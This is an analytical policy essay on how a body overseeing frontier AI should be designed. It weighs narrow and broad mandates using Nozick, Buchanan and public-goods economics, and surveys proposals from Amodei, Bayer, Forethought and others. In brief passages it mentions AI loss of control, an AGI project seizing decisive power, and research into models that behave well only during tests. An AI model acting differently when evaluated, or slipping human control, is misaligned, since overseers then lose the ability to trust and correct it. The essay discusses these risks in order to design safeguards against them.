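# What a body overseeing frontier AI should do, and how its revenues and powers should be limited

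## What kind of body is meant, and what it could be asked to do

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Only a few companies have the money and hardware to build them, and the systems are dual-use, so a model that can help find a drug can also help find a poison. In response, researchers, legislators and the companies themselves have proposed new public bodies. Some want an inspectorate with a short list of duties, while others want an organisation that would also pay for research, share the technology with poorer countries, or build frontier AI itself. Here, "overseeing body" means any public or intergovernmental organisation with authority over frontier AI, whether it regulates developers or builds AI.

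The United States may face this choice soon. Legislation had largely stalled by the end of November 2026, but *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that this could change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress.

### Compute, model weights and public goods

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips running for months in data centres. Analysts call this processing capacity "compute" and measure a training run's use of it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times that of GPT-2.

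Regulators like compute as a yardstick because the size of a training run is known before it starts, whereas a developer often learns what a model can do only after training it. Chips are also physical objects from a concentrated industry. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But training methods improve. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls roughly tenfold every two years, so a fixed threshold will in time miss systems as capable as those it once caught.

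Training produces a long list of numbers, the model weights, which determine how the system responds to any input. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough chips can run the system without the developer's consent. In September 2024 Belfield wrote that no company's security was yet likely to stop theft by organised cybercriminals, let alone by a capable state.

A public good, such as street lighting, is something that many people can use at once and that is hard to withhold from those who don't pay. Private actors supply too little of it because they cannot charge everyone who benefits. A published method for making AI systems more reliable is also a public good, and Ho and colleagues observe that AI safety may be underfunded by default for this reason.

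### Three kinds of body

A national regulator polices developers within one country's jurisdiction. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes following the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration. He argues that a qualified third party should have to test models above a compute threshold, and that the government should be able to block a release that presents unacceptable risks. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, favours a commission of about five members and notes that such a body could be relatively weak or extraordinarily powerful, depending on its design. Two more drastic bills before Congress, from September 2026, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced development until the department had its staff and rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat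 calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

Some proposals call for a semi-private body instead of a government regulator. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026) raises the prospect that the industry and the administration will converge on a body like FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers and is supervised by a federal agency. A few days earlier, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had proposed a similar industry-funded organisation of technical experts, which would work under government oversight and review models before release, as ChinaTechNews.com's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026) reports.

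An international agency would set common rules and check that countries or companies keep them. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes and also helps countries use nuclear technology. Ho and colleagues describe checks ranging from self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement, through reviews of each country's regulations, to inspections of large data centres. A proposal by Trager and others, summarised in the literature review *International AI Institutions*, would have the agency certify jurisdictions, and certified countries would put up trade barriers against the rest.

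Governments and companies have taken up the idea in different forms. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI has called for a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks and give the technology to those who follow the rules. His colleague Chris Lehane has said that China should be a member, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). China has its own project, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, agreed to found in July 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. These efforts may never produce a single agency. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses the alternative of a "regime complex", a patchwork of overlapping institutions with none in charge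 of the others.

A joint project is a body through which several governments develop frontier AI together. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, which would move the largest training runs into heavily secured facilities. The research organisation Forethought models its proposal on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. In Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the United States would run the project day to day, and other members would have real influence over a small number of decisions. Miotti's "Multilateral AGI Consortium", another proposal in *International AI Institutions*, is the most far-reaching version. It would operate the only advanced AI facility in the world, while a moratorium stopped everyone else from developing AI above a set level of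 compute.

The three kinds can coexist. Belfield wants national regulators, an agency that harmonises and monitors their work, and a project that builds the AI.

### The possible functions, from protective to productive

The list below runs from work that only guards against harm to work that produces something.

1. Gathering information. Developers report planned training runs, large data centres and safety incidents. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force sits near this end of the list: its head has the job of planning responses to AI-enabled threats, according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*.
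2. Setting safety rules. The body decides how developers must test, secure and release their models.
3. Licensing and stopping. Developers need permission before they train or release a model, or the body can block or reverse a release. This is contested ground in Washington, where a Trump administration executive order rules out mandatory licensing before release.
4. Verifying compliance. Auditors test models, read records and inspect data centres.
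5. Controlling inputs. The body tracks or restricts chips, data or the models themselves. Under Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries that comply with the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips.
6. Supporting safety research. This means work on understanding dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reducing it, and deploying the systems safely.
7. Running shared infrastructure, such as computing centres for researchers or a common database of incidents. The open-source group LAION has asked for an international facility with at least 100,000 top-grade AI chips.
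8. Distributing access or benefits. Ho and colleagues point to Gavi, which negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for low-income countries. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* includes a global fund for AI under the heading of common benefits.
9. Promoting the industry. The body helps AI to grow and spread. Nindler's proposed enforcement agency, also covered in *International AI Institutions*, would have a mission "to accelerate and enlarge the contribution of artificial intelligence to peace, health and prosperity".
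10. Building frontier AI.

A narrow mandate covers roughly the first five, and a broad mandate adds some or all of the rest. But even a strictly protective body would do some safety research, if only to build its own tests. Ho and colleagues count the study and evaluation of dangerous capabilities as safety research, and an auditor has to know how to test models for those capabilities.

In 2023, Ho and colleagues gave an early outline of these choices, for international institutions only. They listed eight functions, judged which of four objectives each would serve, and sketched four institutions that could carry out the functions.

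| Function | Spreading beneficial technology | Harmonising regulation | Safe development and use | Managing geopolitical risk | Possible institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct or support safety research | No | No | Maybe | No | AI Safety Project |
| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Yes | No | Yes | No | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Develop frontier AI | Maybe | No | Maybe | Maybe | Frontier AI Collaborative |
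| Distribute and enable access to AI | Yes | No | Maybe | Maybe | Frontier AI Collaborative |
| Set safety norms and standards | No | Yes | Yes | No | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Support implementation of standards | No | Yes | Yes | No | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Monitor compliance | No | No | Maybe | Yes | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Control inputs | No | No | Maybe | Yes | Advanced AI Governance Organization |

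The column for safe development and use is the only one without a "no". Every function might serve safety, including building frontier AI. Ho and colleagues suggest that a public developer could use its own systems to repair security holes in critical infrastructure or to watch for misuse. A law that gave a body only the goal of making AI safe would therefore rule out very little. To keep the body's role narrow, legislators would have to name the activities it may carry out.

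The table includes licensing only as a part of monitoring compliance, has no separate row for promoting the industry, and does not cover money. Ho and colleagues do not claim that their grouping is the best one, and they expect that some institutions would merge.

### Tasks, money and capabilities

Legislators can limit the tasks a body may take on and the money it may raise, keep and spend. They can also limit the capabilities it may hold and use, such as confidential information, chips, model weights and AI systems. Limiting one of these three does not automatically limit the others.

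Amodei's proposal would limit the power to block a model to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. This limit does not settle who pays the testers or what they may keep after a test. Hassabis proposes an industry-funded organisation, but a government laboratory funded each year by Congress could run the same tests. An industry-funded body could also have strong powers. Chowdhury has proposed one that would be funded by unconditional payments from AI companies and could still order those companies to change their models or stop the models from being used.

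A body's capabilities can also determine whether a task has any effect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which the US government's AI testing centre must evaluate each frontier model before release. The centre cannot block a release, and developers may go ahead if it misses the deadline. The centre's staff and tools therefore limit what the requirement can achieve.

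A body with very few tasks can also hold great power. Suppose a treaty creates an agency whose only job is to inspect large data centres and confirm that nobody is carrying out an undeclared training run. To do this thoroughly, its inspectors would want to see what the chips are computing, so they would see every developer's training methods, data and weights. No company has that view of its rivals. An inspector who copied the weights would need only the chips to run the systems. Ho and colleagues expect some states to stay out of an inspection regime for a related reason, the fear that inspectors could pass state secrets to their adversaries.

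The same task can require much less knowledge with a different method. Belfield describes a proposal by Shavit in which the auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists privacy-preserving verification among the mechanisms that international proposals depend on but that do not yet meet the standard governance would need. Until such tools do, a treaty that limits the agency's task would also have to limit what inspectors may see, copy and keep.

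### Three positions on the mandate

The narrow position is that the overseeing body should handle protection and security and leave all other work to others. It would monitor developers, set safety rules, verify compliance and stop dangerous activity.

The broad position is that one body should both police frontier AI and help to produce or spread its benefits. The agency Belfield proposes would have this "dual mandate", promoting research, access and benefit-sharing while developing safeguards and monitoring compliance.

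The middle position is that the state should pay for public goods such as safety research, but through a separate body. Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project is one model for this. The body with the power to police developers would keep its narrow mandate.

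## Arguments from political theory for and against a body confined to protection

The narrow position takes an idea that political theorists have long applied to the whole state and applies it to one public body. Classical liberals held that a government should protect people against violence, theft and fraud, enforce their contracts, and do little else. In the 1970s the American philosopher Robert Nozick argued that nothing could justify a state that did more. The economist James Buchanan also started with protection, but he gave the state a second role, supplying public goods.

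### How a protection agency becomes a state

Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) starts from people who have rights but no government, a condition that John Locke called the state of nature. They are entitled to defend themselves, punish wrongdoers and demand compensation. But each person judges his own case, so people exaggerate their injuries and punish too harshly, and feuds follow. Weak people may be unable to enforce their rights.

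In Nozick's account, people band together for protection, and some firms begin to sell it because nobody wants to be on call all day. Eventually, clients of two agencies quarrel and the agencies disagree about who is right. He considers three outcomes. One agency may keep winning and take over the loser's customers. Each may win near its own base, and people then move or switch agencies until the territory is divided. Or the two may fight evenly, tire of the expense and set up a common court. In every case, nearly everyone in an area ends up under a single system of enforcement.

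Nozick argues that the market for protection collapses into monopoly in a way other markets do not, because the worth of protection depends on how strong everyone else's is. The second-best agency's protection fails when its customer comes into conflict with a client of the best agency, whereas a car still drives even if someone else owns a better one. Customers therefore move to the strongest firm, although none of them intends to create a state.

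Some people still enforce their own rights instead of joining the dominant agency. The agency will stop these "independents" from using methods on its clients that it considers unreliable or unfair. Nozick thinks anyone may resist a risky procedure, so the agency claims no special right to do this, but only it is strong enough to enforce its judgement against everyone. He calls this a de facto monopoly. An agency that has such a monopoly and protects only paying customers is an "ultraminimal state".

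The ban leaves the independents worse off, because they can no longer deter the agency's clients by threatening to punish them, even though their self-help might never have harmed anyone. Nozick's principle of compensation holds that people who forbid a merely risky act for their own safety must compensate those they restrain for the resulting disadvantage. His example is a ban on driving by people with epilepsy. If such a person spends $5,000 a year on taxis and would have spent $3,000 on running a car, the people who benefit from the ban owe him about $2,000 a year.

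The cheapest way to compensate the independents is to protect them. The agency must therefore protect them against its own clients, below cost if they could not otherwise afford it. It then protects everyone in its territory and has become a minimal state. Its clients pay for other people's safety, but Nozick does not call this redistribution, because they owe the independents compensation for the ban. He admits that he has not worked out the details of the principle of compensation, on which the last step of his argument depends.

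### Buchanan's two states

Buchanan separated enforcement from the supply of public goods in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), but he did not advocate protection alone. As Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013) notes, he fully accepted that markets sometimes fail to supply public goods and that collective action could in principle do better.

In Buchanan's account, people first agree to stop preying on one another and settle who owns what. They then appoint an enforcer, the "protective state", which he compares to a referee whom two boys choose before a game of marbles. The referee decides whether somebody has broken a rule and applies the agreed penalty, but he does not write the rules or divide the marbles. His rulings are therefore either accurate or inaccurate.

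The "productive state" is how people provide themselves with public goods. A legislature has to weigh the benefits of these goods against their costs. Its choices may be wise or foolish, but no fact makes them correct or incorrect. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential James Buchanan* (2023) traces the division between the protective and productive state back to Adam Smith, who gave the sovereign the duties of defence and justice, and a third duty to maintain public works that no private person would find worthwhile to keep up.

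Buchanan also shows why limits on revenue matter. Suppose one member of a group decides how much of a public good everyone will buy. If the constitution lets him buy only that good and requires him to fund it with a suitable tax fixed in advance, the others may still come out ahead, even if they get more or less of the good than they wanted. Without such limits, he can tax the others for his own benefit (Buchanan mentions Swiss bank accounts). People then spend money and effort fighting for control of the government, which gains the community as a whole nothing.

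### Which premises carry over to AI

Nozick's point about monopoly applies to the power to stop. If one body permits a training run and another forbids it, only one decision can take effect. Several organisations can do research or testing side by side, so the point does not apply there.

The principle of compensation also applies here, and it can give an overseeing body duties besides stopping people, even under a theory of very limited government. Nozick says that a manufacturer with other profitable options is not disadvantaged when it loses the most profitable one. By that standard, a company that may not release one dangerous model but can sell others has no claim to compensation. A country that must give up frontier AI altogether looks more like one of the independents, because it loses a means of defending itself against whoever keeps the technology. Those who impose the ban would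 then owe it protection, and perhaps the use of defensive AI systems.

Nozick's account of legitimacy is harder to apply to an AI body. His protection agency grows out of the choices of its customers, who can leave it. Legislators or treaty members would create an AI body deliberately, and a developer could not switch to another regulator, so the body's authority would have to come from law and consent.

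Buchanan's referee needs rules that the players have already settled. A limit on training compute can be such a rule, since an inspector can measure a training run and report whether it exceeded the limit. An official deciding whether a model presents an "unacceptable risk", however, has to weigh benefits against dangers, which Buchanan would leave to a legislature.

Finally, Nozick's conclusion is about the whole state, whereas an AI body would exist alongside public universities, hospitals and welfare agencies. Someone who rejects his views on taxation can still want a narrow AI regulator, just as a supporter of public health care doesn't have to want the police to run hospitals. The case for a narrow regulator therefore has to rest on other arguments.

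### Four arguments for a narrow mandate

1. Agreement. An international body can prevent a catastrophe only if rival powers take part. Rival powers all want to avoid catastrophe, but they disagree about privacy, fairness and markets. Therefore the body should deal only with catastrophe.
2. Power. Each added function gives a body more money, more information and more people who depend on it. Whoever controls the body could misuse these. Therefore it should have as few functions as possible.
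3. Openness. Nobody yet knows enough to settle how societies should use very advanced AI or share its gains, and early decisions may be hard to undo. Therefore the body should prevent disasters and leave the other decisions for later.
4. Competence. A public body has limited knowledge. It can tell whether a developer has broken a clear rule more reliably than it can tell which uses of AI will make people's lives better. Therefore it should confine itself to enforcing clear rules.

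### Agreement, and what it may cost

Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* is based on the argument from agreement. The organisation she proposes, IAIGO, would deal only with catastrophic risks from frontier AI, so that countries with very different politics could join. She excludes privacy, bias and market regulation because global agreement on them is out of reach. Groups of countries could adopt stricter rules among themselves, and IAIGO might add branches for ethics or human rights once it was working.

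Bayer gives this small mandate a strong means of enforcement. Many customers use powerful models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. IAIGO would license these APIs and could revoke access for anyone who broke its principles. Bayer concedes that developers could get around the system by using unregistered APIs or running models privately.

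Nozick's later work offers some support for a body confined to protection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he came to think that ethics has several layers and that a society may enforce only the first, respect for people's rights against interference. On this view, people who disagree about the good life can still share a body that enforces those rights.

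A short mandate may fail to attract members because it offers them so little. Nozick concedes in his preface that the minimal state may seem "pale and unexciting". A country with few chips and no frontier developers might ask what it gains from joining a safety inspectorate when it wants access to the technology. In Buchanan's theory, the bargainers do not start as equals, and someone who already does well without an agreement may refuse to sign until the others offer a transfer or a public service he values. According to Econlib's discussion of the book, those who are better at predation than at production may have to be bought off. A leading AI power would be in a strong position to demand such concessions.

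The best reply is that the settlement can include benefits without the inspectors handing them out. Countries could sign a safety treaty and a benefit-sharing treaty on the same day and have a separate fund administer the second. The fund would still have to act on the inspectors' findings, or it would go on rewarding countries that broke the rules. Bayer's premise that a narrower scope brings in more members is plausible, but she argues for it without testing it against the membership of past organisations.

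### The power that a narrow mandate keeps

The second argument has an obvious weakness. A narrow mandate removes research grants and computing centres and keeps the power to inspect, forbid and punish, which is the most dangerous power of all. Coyne (2016), in *The Protective State*, makes this case against Buchanan. He identifies five ways in which the legitimate work of protection can erode liberty:

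- officials interpret open-ended rules;
- institutions change while staying within their formal constraints;
- power moves to the centre;
- people acquire skills that make coercion easier;
- the state acquires equipment that does the same.

An AI inspectorate could fit all five. Its staff would become expert in watching data centres, and a government could later use the monitoring tools they built to watch its critics.

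Nozick sees a related danger in the dominant agency, which might claim, in the name of self-defence, that nobody else may acquire enough power to challenge it. He illustrates the incentive with a game in which two people each decide whether to join a protective association and whether to try to stop the other from joining one. If one belongs to the dominant association and the other stays outside, the member scores 10 and the outsider 0. If both join and each tries to exclude the other, both score 5. If neither joins, each scores some x below 10. Joining and trying to exclude the other beats staying out whatever the other person does. It yields 5 instead of 0 if the other does the same, and 10 instead of x if the other stays out. It also never does worse than joining and letting the other join, so without moral limits each will try to exclude the other.

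Governments might reason in the same way about a body that could stop everyone else's AI projects. Each would want to control it and to prevent rivals from building their own. Nozick points out that a right of self-defence broad enough to justify such bans would defeat itself, because it would also let people forbid the agency's creation.

A defender of the narrow mandate can accept that the power to forbid needs its own limits, and that a short list of functions does not supply them. But adding functions would not make that power safer. If the body also distributed computing time and research money, its leaders could reward developers and scientists who kept quiet about abuses. Buchanan's point about prizes also applies, since people will fight harder to control a body that has more to hand out.

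Another problem is that officials can stretch the word "security". Bayer, for example, wants IAIGO to leave out content regulation, but she lists strategic disinformation among the threats that contribute to existential harm, and she wants licensing to ensure the "ethical use" of frontier systems. An official could cite both phrases to cut off a model for its political output and claim to be preventing catastrophe.

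Legislators can reduce this risk by naming the forbidden acts and the dangers that justify intervention, as Amodei does with his four risks, and by requiring a new vote before anyone adds to the list. A still narrower idea in Forethought's series is to restrict only the most dangerous AI capabilities, especially the ability to do AI research, and to encourage helpful ones such as forecasting. Forethought is unsure whether this is technically feasible.

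Such drafting may eventually fail. According to the Mercatus Center's summary of *The Protective State*, constitutional rules might only postpone the loss of liberty if protection inherently erodes the limits on government. Postponement is still worthwhile if the dangerous period is short or the body's powers lapse when it ends. The objection applies equally to a broad body with the same police powers, so it supports tighter limits or having no such body, but not adding functions.

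### Keeping later choices open

The argument from openness matters most if one project could gain an overwhelming lead. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) consider what happens after somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The first project to build it must decide whom its systems obey, and by default they would obey its governing board. If those systems then speed up AI research enough, they could soon lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Unless others quickly intervened, the project might be able to disarm rival armies, automate nearly the whole economy and stop anyone else from catching up. It would then be a de facto world government, although nobody had designed it as one.

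MacAskill and Hadshar conclude that this possibility strengthens the case for a project led by a coalition of democratic governments under explicitly temporary rules, which members would have to renegotiate after a set number of years, as the members of Intelsat did. Each country's share of the vote would be fixed in advance so that no country could seize control by multiplying its population, perhaps with digital citizens.

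They prefer several governments to one because the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. In a deliberately simple model, they suppose that any democratic leader has a 20% chance of trying to make the project autocratic. If four leaders would all have to go along, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This assumes the four act independently, but a crisis or a shared ideology could turn several governments authoritarian at once. One commenter on the paper makes a similar point and urges designers to guard against failures that happen together.

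This is weaker support for a narrow mandate than it first appears. The body that MacAskill and Hadshar describe would build AGI, the most productive function of all. They keep later choices open by limiting how long the arrangement lasts, and leave its functions broad. They also want countries outside the project to receive major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, since a frightened outsider might steal the model weights or attack, so they treat sharing benefits as a security measure. They hold these views weakly and present them as implications of one scenario, with other considerations set aside. A time limit would also be hard to enforce in that scenario, because once the project can overpower everyone else, nobody outside it can make it renegotiate.

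In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a different kind of temporary guardian, an "AI Nanny" somewhat more intelligent than people and with access to worldwide surveillance. It would protect humanity and hold back more radical AI until people understood it better. Goertzel also wanted it to help abolish disease and scarcity, which goes beyond protection. The proposal would delay one irreversible choice by making another, since people would have to trust the guardian to give up control when the time came.

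Waiting is also open to a moral objection. While the body leaves distribution alone, the gains from AI will still go to somebody, mostly those who own the models and chips. People who share Nozick's view of rights can answer that rights are limits on what anyone may do, so a state does not violate people's rights merely by failing to provide things they need. Nozick adds that showing a position of this kind to be consistent does not show it to be acceptable.

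His answer also suits an AI regulator less well than a night-watchman state. If the regulator licenses three companies and turns away a fourth, it has changed who profits, whatever its mandate. The better defence is that elected legislators should correct the result through taxes and spending, because they, unlike the regulator's technical staff, answer to voters. That defence depends on the legislature acting. If it does nothing for ten years, the first owners may have become too powerful to tax.

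### Competence and human flourishing

Throughout his book, Nozick doubts the wisdom of officials. He asks whether anyone who wanted wise and sensitive people to regulate him for his own good would choose the members of Congress. Limiting the body to the role of Buchanan's referee would partly address this problem, because finding facts takes less wisdom than choosing goals.

Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Roadmap for Governing AI* that AI governance should go beyond protection and advance human flourishing. They object to treating it as a "reactive, punitive, status-quo-defending enterprise". Three of the six tasks they set for it are protective: reducing harm, blocking bad actors, and keeping human control over new capabilities. The others are steering AI towards public goods, preparing the workforce, and strengthening democracy's capacity to direct technology. They call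 for large public investments to support this wider role.

Their strongest argument against a narrow body is that it would miss some kinds of harm. They distinguish risks that come from what a system can do from risks that come from how people use it. For example, testing a program that advises judges on bail can reveal whether its advice is racially biased. But judges may also rely on the program so heavily that the public loses faith in the courts, which testing the program alone would not reveal. They use coal to make a similar point about benefits. Mining injured miners and burning coal heated the climate, but coal also powered growth that made billions of people more secure, which an inspector accountable only for accidents would have little reason to consider.

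However, Allen and colleagues would divide responsibility among various public institutions and democratic mechanisms rather than give it all to one regulator. Court administrators could monitor how judges use software, a research agency could fund useful applications, and a separate inspectorate could deal with catastrophic risks. Their argument therefore counts heavily against a government that offers only protection, but much less against a narrow inspectorate within a government that does more.

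The argument from competence gives good reason to keep the body out of distributing wealth, but it is a poor reason to keep it out of safety research. Frontier AI has few settled rules for the body to apply, and somebody has to find out what makes a model dangerous before a legislature can write them. A body with no research capacity would have to rely on developers' claims about the danger.

### Where the dispute turns on facts

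Moral argument can show who owes a justification and for what. Anyone who gives a body the power to forbid must explain what limits that power and what the people subject to its bans receive in return. If they would leave distribution to others, they must also say who those others are.

The choice among the three positions also depends on questions that no theory of rights can answer: whether inspectors go easy on an industry they must also promote, whether officials police differently when they keep the fines, whether countries would join a safety agency that offered them nothing else, and whether agencies with short mandates keep them short. The case for public research money likewise depends on how much safety work companies would do without it. Older industries and institutions provide evidence on most of these questions. But there is no precedent for a project whose lead grows as fast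 as MacAskill and Hadshar fear, and they do not claim to know how fast, long-lasting or concentrated such progress would be.

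## The economic case for adding safety research and shared infrastructure

The middle position depends on the claim that companies will do too little safety research unless the state pays for some of it. Safety work does not always pass the standard economic test for such claims. Even when it does, the money does not have to go through the body that inspects developers.

### How much of a public good to supply

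The test comes from the American economist Paul Samuelson, who published the mathematics in 1954 and explained it in *Diagrammatic Exposition of a Theory of Public Expenditure* (1955). Everyone has the use of the whole of a public good, unlike bread, which is divided among the people who eat it. KEI's *Social Goods*, a non-profit's collection of definitions, includes national defence among his examples.

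Because everyone shares each unit, its value is the sum of what it is worth to all of them. Samuelson's condition is that society should go on supplying the good up to the point where

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC.

MB₁ is the marginal benefit to the first user, the most that user would pay for one more unit, and so on for each of the n users. MC is the marginal cost of producing that unit. Another unit is worth producing as long as the left side is larger. Buchanan shows in *Pure and Impure Public Goods* that bread fits the same formula. The bread you eat benefits no one else, so every term except yours is zero.

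Markets supply private goods such as bread well, but Samuelson concluded that no decentralised market or voting mechanism could reach the right supply of a public good. People have a reason to understate a public good's value if they expect to pay in proportion to the value they state, and to wait if they expect others to pay.

### A hypothetical testing method

Suppose it would cost $100 million to develop a reliable test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Six companies build frontier models, and the test would be worth $30 million to each because it would help them avoid accidents and lawsuits. Once somebody publishes the test, all six can use it.

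No single company will pay for the method, since it would lose $70 million by doing so. But the six companies together would gain $180 million from the method, which is $80 million more than it costs. If a government charged each company a sixth of the cost, about $16.7 million, each would come out about $13.3 million ahead.

The companies might manage this without a government. Any four of them could pay $25 million each and still gain $5 million apiece. However, the two that stayed out would gain the full $30 million, so every company would prefer to be one of those two, and the group of four might never form.

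Now suppose that one of the six companies is much larger than the others and that the method is worth $120 million to it. The total benefit rises to $270 million, which makes the method a better investment for society. But the case for public money is weaker, because the large company will pay the whole cost itself and still gain $20 million. Government funding would mostly replace money that the company was ready to spend.

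There is still some case for public action. The large company might keep the method secret, in which case a duty to publish would help more than a research grant. It would also stop improving the method too early. Suppose an improvement costs $20 million and is worth $15 million to the large company and $4 million to each of the other five. Its total value of $35 million exceeds its cost, but the large company would lose $5 million by paying for it alone. A public contribution of slightly more than $5 million would be enough for the company to go ahead.

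So far the example has left out everyone who is not a developer. If the method prevents an epidemic, most of the benefit goes to people who never bought anything from these companies. Suppose that 100 million people would each pay $2 for the extra safety. That adds $200 million in value, which makes the method worth developing even if no company wants it. This is the best economic reason for spending public money on AI safety, but the value of the extra safety is very hard to estimate, because nobody knows how likely such an epidemic is or how much a better test would reduce the danger.

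Taxes discourage some work and investment, but the usual condition assumes that they do not distort people's choices, as Bergstrom (1993) notes in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*. If raising a dollar costs the economy $1.30, the $100 million method costs $130 million. That is still less than its $180 million benefit, but an equally expensive method with a total benefit of $120 million would no longer be worth funding.

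Bergstrom also points out that most public decisions leave some people worse off. A small developer might value the method at only $10 million and would lose by paying an equal share. The government could instead charge each company according to its benefit, but then every company would have a reason to claim it doesn't benefit.

### When one contribution is enough and when everyone must contribute

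The six companies needed only one copy of the method, whoever made it. Other public goods depend on everyone's contribution. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three rules for how individual efforts combine into a shared result. Under the usual rule, the result is the sum of the efforts. Under the weakest-link rule, it depends only on the smallest effort, and under the best-shot rule, only on the largest.

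Suppose three laboratories contribute 2, 4 and 9 units of effort. The result is 15 if efforts add up, 2 if only the smallest effort counts (the weakest link), and 9 if only the largest counts (the best shot). One more unit from the first laboratory raises the sum to 16 and the weakest-link result to 3, but leaves the best-shot result at 9. A government with money for one more unit should therefore work out which rule applies before it chooses whom to fund.

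Hirshleifer showed that undersupply is milder than usual for weakest-link goods and worse for best-shot goods. A participant who cuts back on a weakest-link good lowers the result for everyone, including himself, so he cannot rely on the others to make up for it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and reported strong support for it. But companies racing for a market may behave differently from people in an economic experiment.

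The economist Scott Barrett applied a similar scheme to countries in a 2007 book, which Anomaly (2009) reviews in *Why Cooperate?*. One capable country could protect everybody by building a system to deflect an asteroid, while eradicating polio requires every country to take part. Slowing climate change lies between these cases, since it takes many countries but could succeed without a small one such as Monaco. Anomaly adds that a good one country can provide alone can still be undersupplied, even when that country would gain by paying for it, because its leaders would rather have another capable country pay. Similarly, two AI companies that each valued the testing method at $120 million might each wait for the other to fund it.

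Some goods are public only within a group. Buchanan's example in *Which Goods Should Be Public?* is a swimming pool. Members can share it as long as there aren't too many of them, and the club can keep everyone else out. Such "club goods" need less help from the state because the club can charge for membership.

For AI, these distinctions suggest the following sorting. Most kinds of safety work are mixtures, which is consistent with Samuelson's description of his pure public good as a "strong polar case".

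| Kind of work | Whose effort matters | Type of good | Would developers pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Mostly the best effort | Public, if published | Yes, where it improves their products |
| Evaluation methods | The best effort for each test, total effort for covering many dangers | Public if published, club if secret | In part |
| Incident data | Total effort | Public, once pooled | Seldom, because reports embarrass them |
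| Secure test facilities | The weakest link, for security | Club | Yes, through fees |
| Verification technology | The best effort to invent it, the weakest link to apply it | Public, mainly for governments | Hardly at all |
| Public compute | Depends on its use | Mostly private or club | Yes, for their own projects |

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell, so companies already have a good reason to fund that work. Public money for it might only replace their spending, or help them build more capable models sooner. Public money is likely to add more when the findings would be unwelcome to a company. For example, a researcher might look for ways to show that a model behaves well only during tests. A company gains little by proving this about its own product, but its customers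 and rivals would benefit from knowing.

Once a safety test is public, developers can train their models to pass it without making them any safer. Inspectors will therefore want to keep some tests secret, and outsiders cannot use those tests or easily check them. The need for secrecy weakens the argument for sharing everything, but it gives an inspectorate a reason to employ its own test designers.

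Collecting incident data depends more on a legal duty to report than on funding. When a model causes harm, a report helps every other developer avoid the same mistake, but the company that files it risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit. Requiring every developer to report would address this problem in a way that a grant would not, especially if the rule protected some details from publication. The shared database should be cheap to run compared with frontier training.

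A secure test facility lets outside researchers study a model without copying it. It can handle a limited number of projects at once and can charge its users. But a thief needs to steal only one copy of a model's weights, and can target the least secure one. Five facilities with mediocre security could therefore be worse than one with excellent security, even though five would have room for more research.

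The case for public money is clearest for verification technology, such as methods for proving that a data centre is not being used for a forbidden training run. Governments want this technology so that they can trust each other's promises, but a developer would have little to sell. One laboratory might invent the method, but it would work only if every country with large data centres allowed its use. Rival governments would also have to trust the equipment. China and the United States might reasonably suspect that each other's devices were being used to spy, so they might have to pay for the research jointly or at least inspect each other's designs.

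Public compute is the weakest candidate because only one researcher can use a chip at a time and its owner can easily charge for it. The public benefit comes from what researchers do with the chips. Giving them free computing time would support a public good if they had to use it for safety studies and publish the results. Letting them train any model they liked would subsidise AI capabilities, which might be sensible industrial policy, but the safety argument doesn't justify it.

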